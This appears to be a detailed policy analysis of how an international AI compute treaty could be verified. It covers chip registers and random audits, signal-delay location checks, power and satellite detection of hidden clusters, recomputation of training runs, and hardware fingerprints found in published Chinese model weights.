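The MIRI draft treaty would go further and forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would take about 18 days to do 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft requires approval for a training run. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

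This rule would make violations much easier to prove. After the deadline for moving chips, a room with 100 undeclared H100s would be a breach whatever the chips were doing, so inspectors wouldn't have to show that anyone had trained a model on them.

The limit is less strict than it looks. It would allow about 20 of Huawei's 910Cs or 107 H20s in one place, because those chips are rated lower than H100s. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 325 H100s, which could be split into 21 groups of the permitted size. Linking the groups over ordinary networks would waste a lot of their computing power, but the groups would be legal until someone used them for a prohibited run.

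The coalition's intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would do most of the searching for chips to move. They could probably deal with a company that was hiding chips from its own government. If the government itself were hiding them, its police would be no help, and other countries would have to find the chips from outside. No country has tried a scheme like this, and the drafters propose to introduce their agreement in stages.

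### Counting on site

Inspectors don't need to check every chip in a declared data centre. If a share p of the entries in the register are false, and inspectors check n of them at random, then:

**chance of finding at least one discrepancy = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Share of false entries | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
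| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

At a site with 100,000 declared chips, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1,000 were missing. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so random checks suit very large data centres.

Random samples work less well for choosing which sites to visit, because a country could put all its false entries in one place. China's national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities. If 5% of them had false counts, 59 random visits would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one did, the chance would be about 5%. Inspectors would do better to visit all the largest sites and sample the rest.

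A single discrepancy also proves little, because chips go out for repair and clerks make mistakes. If honest errors affected 0.5% of entries, inspectors who checked 300 entries would find at least one error 78% of the time. They would need to agree in advance how many discrepancies justify a full count.

The formula assumes that the owner can't prepare for the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a US bill for listing "periodic" audits as an acceptable check, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

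Of these measures, on-site counts are the most ready to use, because they need trained staff and permission to enter but no new technology. They miss any chips in buildings that aren't on the list.

### Location checks by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. A reference server at a known place sends it a message, the chip answers, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

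**greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip delay in milliseconds**

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. A slow response doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because a congested network can delay the signal from a nearby chip. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved place, but not that it has moved to a forbidden one. A disconnected chip doesn't respond at all, so the system's operator would have to treat a long silence as a reason for a visit.

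Signal delay works best for checking whether a chip has left its approved country, which is what US officials want to know. A treaty inspector in China would want to know which building a chip is in. If a chip took 5 milliseconds to answer a server in Beijing, it could be anywhere within 500 kilometres, an area that includes a large part of northern China. Inspectors could put reference servers inside each monitored site, but every extra millisecond of delay in the chip or network would still add 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

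The check is also only as trustworthy as the software that responds to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than hardware-based ones, which would need much more research. It argues they would still deter smuggling to big data centres, where someone would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for large sites but weaker for small ones, where there are fewer locations to fake.

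### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working system for finding and counting chips in service. Customers install a small program on their servers, which sends data on the chips' use, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't change anything on the server, and Nvidia publishes its code so that customers can inspect it. The system uses these data and communication delays to assess the chips' location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

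On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has said that tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries, so the software probably covers 1% of them or less. The company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties are, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

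The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported American chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill then, though it has passed one every year for decades.

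The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose signal-delay checks, but it could also settle for site audits or sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

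Even the strictest version of these rules would do little to establish a baseline count of chips in service. The committee's text covers chips when someone exports them or transfers them abroad, so it seems to leave out chips that stay where they are. It also doesn't cover Huawei's chips, or American chips in the United States, which China would presumably want to count.

Companies and lawmakers have disagreed about whether the checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Nvidia's November announcement weakens the association's objection, at least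 for newer chips. According to Infobae, researchers at Georgetown's CSET concluded in September that signal-delay checks were also the cheapest option.

Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply that the bill can't be read to require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely, or software that stops them working outside an approved area (Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but software that reports to an outside server still has to be secure. This reply also wouldn't persuade China to let an American company monitor its data centres. An international inspectorate would need a system that both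 countries had examined and neither controlled.

### How much power a hidden cluster would draw

A large undeclared data centre has to get electricity from somewhere. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network add roughly 500 watts per chip, and cooling adds about 200. For the 32,500 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days:

**32,500 × (700 + 500 + 200) watts ≈ 45.5 megawatts**

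Almost all of that power becomes heat, which the building has to release day and night. A site of that size needs a substation, rows of cooling equipment and usually backup generators, all of which satellites can photograph. Infrared images might also show the heat. But many factories draw as much power, so inspectors would need other evidence to tell a data centre from a metalworks.

The type of chip makes a large difference. The table leaves out cooling. Its figures for Blackwell chips are based on 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72, with each chip counted as 2.5 H100e. For Huawei's chips, it uses the ratio of power to computing at the company's Horinger data centre.

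| Size of cluster | Blackwell chips | H100s | Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 H100e | 0.23 MW | 0.39 MW | 0.68 MW |
| 5,000 H100e | 3.6 MW | 6 MW | 10.5 MW |
| 32,500 H100e | 23 MW | 39 MW | 68 MW |

A country hiding a training cluster would therefore prefer smuggled Blackwells, which draw about a third as much power as Huawei's chips for the same rated speed. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, power draw is almost no help in finding a cluster, because even one built with Huawei's chips would draw less than a megawatt, and many ordinary buildings use that much.

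Dispersal also makes chips harder to find. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 450,000 chips in one place would draw about 630 megawatts, which analysts would probably notice. If the chips were spread evenly over 90 sites, each site would draw only 7 megawatts, which would be harder to notice.

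### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good test of outside observation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds chips with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s and supplies 170 megawatts to its computing equipment. The estimate combines satellite images with a model of cooling equipment, company disclosures, and data on which chips Huawei had available and how efficient they are.

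The satellite images show that only two of the campus's three zones have enough cooling for AI work. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning cooling fan leaves coloured streaks in the picture. Epoch AI used those streaks, along with parked cars and signs of finished construction, to judge when each building began operating.

| Date of evidence | Buildings running | Computing power (H100e) | Power for computing |
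|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW |

The dates are fairly accurate but not exact. Building 4 still had a crane over it on 5 March 2026 and was running by 12 May, so an analyst could be wrong by up to ten weeks about when its 22,000 H100e came into service. Forecasts are less certain. Epoch AI expects another building to be operating by late December because a local government announced its completion in September and Epoch AI allows three months to install the servers.

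Epoch AI gives no margin of error for its estimate of 81,000 H100e. One important input is the share of racks in use, which Epoch AI takes from a reported figure of about 76% for the whole Horinger development area. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimate would fall by about 21% to 64,000 if the true share at Huawei's buildings were 60%, and rise by about 32% to 107,000 if every rack were full.

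The error would be larger if analysts assumed the wrong chip. Cameras can't see the chips through the roof, and 170 megawatts could run about 142,000 H100s, three-quarters more than the estimate. Epoch AI could assume Ascend chips because it knew that Huawei owned the building. If the owner were unknown, an analyst could estimate the power and still be uncertain about the computing power by a factor of three.

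Horinger was also easy to find because officials held a ceremony when work began in 2023, Huawei disclosed information about the site, and the local government published updates. A secret project would have no such publicity, so analysts would have to search a very large country for a building that might not look like a data centre. A cluster inside an existing factory might need little visible construction.

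Horinger also holds only a small part of China's computing power. Its 81,000 H100e are about 4.5% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts in the country, so inspectors would need to find about 22 sites of that size to locate them all. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the site has just 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The chips on China Telecom's network

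Analysts can also search for chips over the internet. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. US rules bar the export of these chips to China. Lava recognised them through Nvidia's monitoring software, which outsiders can sometimes reach, but Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

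This is fairly strong evidence that the chips exist and that someone in China Telecom's network uses them. It doesn't show how they arrived or who owns them, since a telecom company may host equipment for its customers. Nvidia did not deny the finding. It called smuggling insignificant, at less than half of one percent in recent court cases, but those cases include only smuggling that investigators detected.

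Even 32 chips would matter under the draft treaty. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the B200, they total 80 H100e, five times what the draft would allow outside a monitored site. Running at 40% of peak, they could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a year. An inspector with Lava's evidence would know that a violation probably existed but not where the chips were.

Searches like Lava's are cheap, and anyone can do them from abroad. But they find only equipment that operators have left visible, so they provide little evidence about careful operators, and the number found can't be used to estimate the total.

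### Suppliers, staff and informants

A secret data centre also needs transformers, cooling units, network switches and people to install them. Purchase records could show that a company had bought far more of this equipment than its declared sites required. These records are useful because they are separate from the chips' paperwork, but many suppliers for a Chinese site would be Chinese. Inspectors would then have to rely on the government they were checking, unless the buyer needed foreign parts.

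People are harder to control than records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and they think interviews could expose a hidden site if employees' accounts conflicted. How well either method would work is unclear and depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

The formula for random checks also gives a rough idea of how the chance of a report depends on the number of people who know about a site. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. Small sites are also harder to detect this way because they need fewer people.

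In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report chip smuggling to the Commerce Department (Fang (2026), in *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*). The bill would also offer them confidentiality and protection from retaliation, according to *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (Rocco), published by a group that endorsed the bill. These incentives might work well for an employee of a server dealer in Singapore, but an engineer at a secret Chinese government site would risk far more, and American law couldn't protect him in China.

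Intelligence agencies can combine all these sources without the other country's consent, but showing their evidence would often expose how they got it. If the US government told an international inspectorate that a warehouse contained 5,000 chips, the inspectors might be able to check the claim only by going there.

### Access, secrecy and small sites

The draft treaty therefore includes challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to see a suspicious site that the country has not declared. A government could object that the building is a military base or that a visit would expose a company's models and customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself. That would discourage stalling, but it would also let a rival demand entry to sensitive sites on weak evidence. Negotiators would therefore probably limit the number of demands.

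A full register of chips would help inspectors, but it would also show a spy or saboteur where a country's most valuable data centres are. Inspectors could keep the locations of small sites sealed until they chose one to visit, but this would work only if the country could not alter the sealed list.

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verification overall. They treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task that would rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which could offer some assurance with little preparation. They consider satellite images and public information less robust supplements. The Horinger case supports that ranking, because the images were most informative once analysts knew whose building they were looking at.

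Their assessment covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for months. A hidden cluster for a run of 10^26 FLOP would fit that definition, and its power supply, construction and staff would give inspectors several chances to find it. A cluster of 325 H100s would be too small to fit the definition, drawing about half a megawatt and needing only a few dozen servers and a handful of staff. Inspectors enforcing a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to rely heavily on informants and luck to detect it.

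## Checking what the chips are used for

Inspectors who have found every chip in a data centre still don't know whether its operators are serving customers or training a model that an agreement forbids. In the best-developed method for finding out, developers record their training runs, and inspectors repeat small parts of the calculations to see whether the results match.

### Recomputing a declared training run

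Yonadav Shavit set out such a scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. One part of the scheme is to monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can gather a large number outside the system. The rest works roughly as follows:

1. While a chip is working, its built-in software (firmware) occasionally records a fingerprint of the model's weights (its parameters). The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the weights but would be different if they were.
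2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, with the code, the training data in order, the random numbers used and copies of the model saved at intervals, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which run each one came from.
4. Inspectors choose some stretches of the transcript at random. They start from one checkpoint, repeat the training and see whether they arrive at the next.

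The fingerprints are necessary because a developer could record a legal run honestly and leave out an illegal one. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100e. If a run of 10^26 FLOP used 32,500 of them, inspectors would need to randomly sample about 260 chips to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run (counting each H100e as one chip). For a run of 10^24 FLOP on 325 chips, they would need to sample about 26,000. The firmware hasn't been built, so inspectors can't yet take either sample.

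Repeating parts of a run need not cost much. Suppose a developer saves 10,000 checkpoints during a 90-day run on 32,500 H100s, or one about every 13 minutes. Inspectors who repeated 300 of the stretches between checkpoints would redo 3% of the work and have a 95% chance of finding a false stretch if 1% were false. At an assumed $2 an hour per H100, the run would cost about $140 million and the checks $4.2 million. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint might take up 14 terabytes, so storing all of them at $20 a terabyte would add $2.8 million. Together, the checks and storage would cost about 5% as much as the run.

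A developer might also invent a transcript that seems to lead to the right weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested defences against this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One defence relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits its most recent training examples unusually well, so inspectors can test whether the declared data was used shortly before a checkpoint. The defences caught every attack known from earlier research, but the models were far smaller than today's, and a government would have more time and money to invent new attacks.

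### Why repeated calculations give different answers

Two computers can carry out the same training run correctly and still get slightly different results, because they round numbers as they go and may add them in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example of eight numbers that have 102 possible sums, depending on the order of addition.

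Different chips divide long sums among their processors in different ways, so their results can differ slightly. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so these differences can build up. Two models trained on different types of GPU can therefore end up with different weights, even if they were trained on the same data in the same order with the same random numbers.

Inspectors could accept small differences, but a cheat could then hide changes within the tolerance. Or they could require an exact match and repeat the work on the same model of chip with the same software. To check a run on Huawei's chips, they would need Huawei chips that they trusted. Developers have their own reasons to want exact repetition, since it helps them find faults. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at ByteDance, describes a method for debugging large training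 runs that relies on bit-for-bit agreement.

Researchers have also made training produce identical results on different types of Nvidia GPU. They calculated with extra precision and recorded how the first machine rounded borderline numbers, so that the second could round them the same way. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is almost 14,000 times larger, and its developers spread the training over tens of thousands of chips.

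Disputes would also take little computation to settle if results agreed exactly. If a developer and an inspector disagreed about the result of a million training steps, they could compare fingerprints at the halfway point, then halfway through the half that contained the first difference, and so on. After about 20 comparisons they would find the disputed step and could recompute only that one. But if both parties are honest and their machines simply round differently, the search would find only a harmless rounding difference.

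### Slow links between groups of chips

A cap on network speed could prevent large training runs without anyone examining the model. Chips training a large model together have to exchange updates to all its weights, while chips serving customers only receive questions and send back answers, which take up very little data. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within small groups of chips and only slow links between groups.

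Nick Corvino's figures for casual chatbot use imply up to 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100, or 800 million for a group of 64. At three bytes per token, the group would need about 5 megabits per second. If inspectors capped its outside link at 10 megabits per second, one full 2-terabyte update to a trillion-parameter model would take 18.5 days to send. In practice it would take less time, because images and video would need a higher cap and developers can compress their updates.

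A group can still train a model by itself. The table shows how long this would take at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. It includes 10^23 FLOP because the MIRI draft treaty sets that lower limit for further training of an existing model.

| H100s in the group | Time for 10^23 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 64 | 46 days | 15 months |
| 256 | 11 days | 114 days |

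Groups of 16 chips look safe, but they are too small to serve the largest models. At 8 bits each, LongCat-2.0's 1.6 trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of 20 H100s. Negotiators would have to either accept groups too small for these models or allow larger ones that can do a fair amount of prohibited training.

The United States tried a mild version of this idea when it restricted chips with fast links, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s, which have slower links. A treaty would need a far tighter cap on link speed, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had added cables to connect the chips.

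### Power readings and chip activity

Training also tends to show in a data centre's power use. Thousands of chips calculate and then wait for data at the same time, so their combined power draw rises and falls sharply. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. When chips are serving customers, power use mostly follows demand. Power meters are useful to inspectors because they can sit outside the servers and reveal little about the model.

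However, Meta had no reason to disguise its power use. A dishonest operator could run meaningless calculations to smooth out the swings, and reinforcement learning looks much like serving. Meta's observation therefore doesn't provide an error rate for inspecting such an operator.

A meter for a whole site would also miss small runs. A cluster of Huawei chips equal to 325 H100s would account for only 0.4% of the computing power supply at Huawei's Horinger data centre. Inspectors would need meters on individual racks and a reliable record of what each rack was supposed to be doing.

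The chip can provide more detail, since processors already count events such as memory reads to help programmers find faults. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* describes an early attempt to use such events to work out where a program keeps its data. This would help with Shavit's fingerprints, because a monitor has to find the weights in memory before it can record them. The researchers first collected every memory event and processed the records afterwards, which would have been impractical on the device. The experiment did not produce a usable monitor.

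If the reports that Nvidia's newer chips sign included a count of operations, inspectors could calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run. They still couldn't use the count to tell training from inference, and it would be reliable only if operators couldn't alter the firmware that did the counting.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification, so that a violator would have to defeat several of them. Three layers use equipment and three rely mainly on people.

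| Layer | What it could contribute | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Signed records of what a chip has done | Needs development |
| Network taps | Records of data passing between chips, which inspectors can compare with recomputed samples | Needs development |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical readings that reveal undeclared work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden runs or false records | Could start early |
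| Interviews | Conflicts between employees' accounts | Could start early |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other country's consent | Already in use |

Several weak layers can together make a strong system. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of missing a violation and the layers were independent, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.07%. The 30% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the miss rate for any of the six.

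But some violations would defeat several layers at once. Inspectors can attach network taps and sensors only in data centres they know about. A hidden site would escape both, and its operators would be unlikely to send in signed reports from the chips. If each of the three remaining layers still had a 30% chance of missing the violation, the chance that all of them missed it would be 2.7%, though the operators could make it much higher by choosing their staff carefully.

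Interviews are more promising at declared sites. An inspector could ask engineers separately what they trained last month, then compare their answers with the training transcript and the power readings. To support a false transcript of a large run, dozens of people would have to remember the same story.

### What Article VII would restrict

Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty would let inspectors continuously oversee how declared chips are used. Scher and colleagues list most of the methods above, including on-site inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms, and rerunning declared workloads at the inspectors' own facility. The technical body could choose among them and change the mix as methods improved.

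The article also allows limits on how chips operate. The technical body could slow the links between chips, or cap how fast chips calculate or access memory, to make inference easier to tell from training. It could also restrict the numerical precision chips use, which would help distinguish AI from other scientific computing. These limits would slow some legal work, so operators would have reason to object.

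If the technical body decided that no available method gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off. This rule is the most practical part of the article because a meter can easily show whether a rack is on, even if its readings can't be used to distinguish training from inference. The parties could therefore enforce the agreement before anyone had solved the harder problems. But the rule would be expensive for countries with many chips that lack monitoring features, and they would press the technical body to accept weak evidence.

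Article VII would allow different treatment for different sites, depending on how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are for national security. Governments would probably refuse to sign without an allowance like this. It would also create an obvious place to cheat, since a few hundred H100s in a military computing centre could do a run at the draft's limit.

### Preparation time and secrecy

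Some inspections could begin within months of an agreement, because they need only people, cameras and ordinary power meters. The technical methods would take longer. Cryptographic proofs would let a developer prove that each training step followed the rules without showing the model. Their supporters expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months and to add less than 10% to the cost of training. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. These estimates come from people who want to build the systems, so negotiators should probably allow for delays.

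New security features would then have to spread through the stock of chips. If Huawei added them to all its chips and made 1 million H100e a year, about 38% of the computing power in China would still lack them after three years, by the same calculation used for the baseline. Externally attached devices could cover old chips sooner.

Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Repeating part of a training run requires the developer's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. A network tap might also record customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues therefore want verification to be confidential. Inspectors could, for example, repeat the computation inside a sealed facility that both countries had examined, and only a pass or fail result would leave it.

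The host country would fear that the machines in that facility leaked its secrets, and the inspecting country would fear that the host had rigged them to report a pass. One possible answer is to supply more machines than needed and let each side choose some at random to take apart. That would find a fault common to all the machines but could miss a single altered one, so somebody would also have to guard the rest.

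Governments would be even less willing to expose military models. An inspector might learn a model's purpose just from its training data. A sealed facility could help, but officials would have to trust it with secrets they don't share with most of their own employees.

### Hardware traces in published models

Most of these checks need the developer's cooperation. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, reported a method that needs only the published weights. He found signs that developers had created the starting weights of six Chinese models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China.

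Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting weights. A generator produces them from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the most widely used software for this work, divides the job among parallel workers on the GPU. In a simplified version, each worker fills positions at regular intervals:

**position of a worker's kth value = worker's number + (k − 1) × total number of workers**

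According to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first worker on a chip fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, and positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. Chips with different numbers of workers therefore put the same values in different places.

The number of workers depends on the chip's number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), its main processing units. Each SM in the Hopper and Blackwell generations can run 2,048 workers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

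| Nvidia chips | SMs | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the weights, but a few can keep their starting values. For example, a language model has weights for every token it might read, and those for a token that never appears in the training data may stay unchanged. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce such values.

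A search that large will turn up some good matches by chance. DePue's statistical model put the best chance match at about 8 standard deviations above random variation, Kasanmascheff reports, while the strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. He also tested the recovered settings on weights he had left out of the search. Coincidence is therefore very unlikely to explain the matches, if the statistical model is sound.

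### Tests on real chips

DePue then ran the starting procedure on physical chips. The table combines results from Kasanmascheff and a Russian account, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

| Model | Chip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | Reproduced all 57,344 surviving values |
| DeepSeek-V3 | B300 | Did not reproduce them |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B300 | Reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows exactly |
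| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | H100 | Did not reproduce them |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 | Matched all 13 surviving rows |

Of the other 24 rows in V4-Flash, 16 matched closely and training had partly changed the remaining 8. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. The failures show that the test can tell the two generations apart.

Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the disclosures every time. This is encouraging, but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% at the 95% confidence level. The developers disclosed which chips they used for training, while the method detects which kind of chip created the starting weights. The agreement therefore suggests that developers usually create the starting weights and train the model on the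 same kind of chip, at least when they have nothing to hide.

### The six models

Two of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, match the B200 or B300. The other four match the GB200 or GB300: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the six models come from at most five initial training runs.

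An AMD chip could leave the same pattern. The MI300X has 304 processing units, and DePue reproduced the layouts on one with only 148 or 152 units active. He could rule out an AMD chip for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips calculate some starting values slightly differently. Among 377 surviving values where the two makers' results differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

DePue considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this unusual way. That seems right for MiniMax-M3 but a little less certain for the four models with 152 units, since 152 is exactly half of 304 and splitting a chip in two is a more natural choice than switching off an odd number of units. Even if the chips were AMD's, they wouldn't be legal imports, because the United States also restricts this AMD hardware, as The Vanguard notes.

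The latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all show patterns matching Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. This supports Epoch AI's guess, based on job advertisements, that Chinese developers rarely pre-train large models on domestic chips. But these results can't establish how common domestic chips are, because the method detects patterns from Nvidia-style GPUs and might miss a model trained on Huawei chips. A Hopper match also can't distinguish H800s that China bought legally from smuggled H100s, since both have 132 streaming multiprocessors.

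### What the traces cannot show

The traces come from when a developer created the starting weights, a step that might take minutes, so they don't prove that the same chips did the weeks of training that followed. DePue's report says the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", according to The Vanguard. A model can also have a mixed history. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code are mostly from the Hopper era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

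The traces also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developers got access. Those questions matter most for the accounting, and other evidence on them conflicts. In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* notes other reports that DeepSeek used Blackwells in data centres outside China, which would leave the same traces.

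Michael Kratsios, a White House official, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. DePue's result for Kimi K3 is consistent with both claims. The models were all released before the US rule on remote access took effect in November, so proof that a company had trained one on rented Blackwells wouldn't by itself show that anyone had broken export controls.

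DePue's estimates of the number of chips used are much weaker than his identification of the chips. For V4-Flash, he estimates 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. He assumes the chips that created the weights also did the training and ran at 35% of their rated speed. If the rated speed is the 16-bit rate, the narrower range implies 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, several times the draft treaty's limit.

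He estimates about 12,000 Blackwells for the five largest runs together, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. At 2.5 H100e each, that would be 30,000 H100e, about 1% of ChinaTalk's total for China. Smuggling or renting could easily have supplied that many. Financial Express mentions a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for ByteDance alone. The Vanguard says the researchers are not confident in their estimates.

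### How far others have confirmed the result

Independent confirmation is still limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he hasn't named them. Soha, citing an analysis from 14 November, reports that the public code covered five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. By then, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue has offered his scripts and test results to reviewers, and anyone can rent the chips, so others could settle the main technical question fairly quickly.

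Some earlier claims point to the same conclusion. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* said DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. Such reports relied on people whose evidence outsiders couldn't examine. DePue's evidence is narrower, but other researchers can test it.

The method works only if researchers have a model's weights and recognisable traces survive in them. DePue found no traces in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model, but their absence is not evidence of which chips DeepSeek used. The official who spoke to Reuters had expected DeepSeek to remove such traces before release. If it tried, it evidently missed those in V4-Flash, but developers now know what researchers look for.

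The method could still help inspectors check declarations, and it might identify the hardware behind some of the popular models for which Ríos and colleagues found no disclosure. Under an agreement, inspectors could also run it on unpublished models at declared sites. If a developer had declared only Huawei chips but the weights matched a Blackwell chip, inspectors would have good reason to repeat parts of the run and ask where the Blackwell was. But a government that trained a model in secret would be unlikely to give inspectors the weights.
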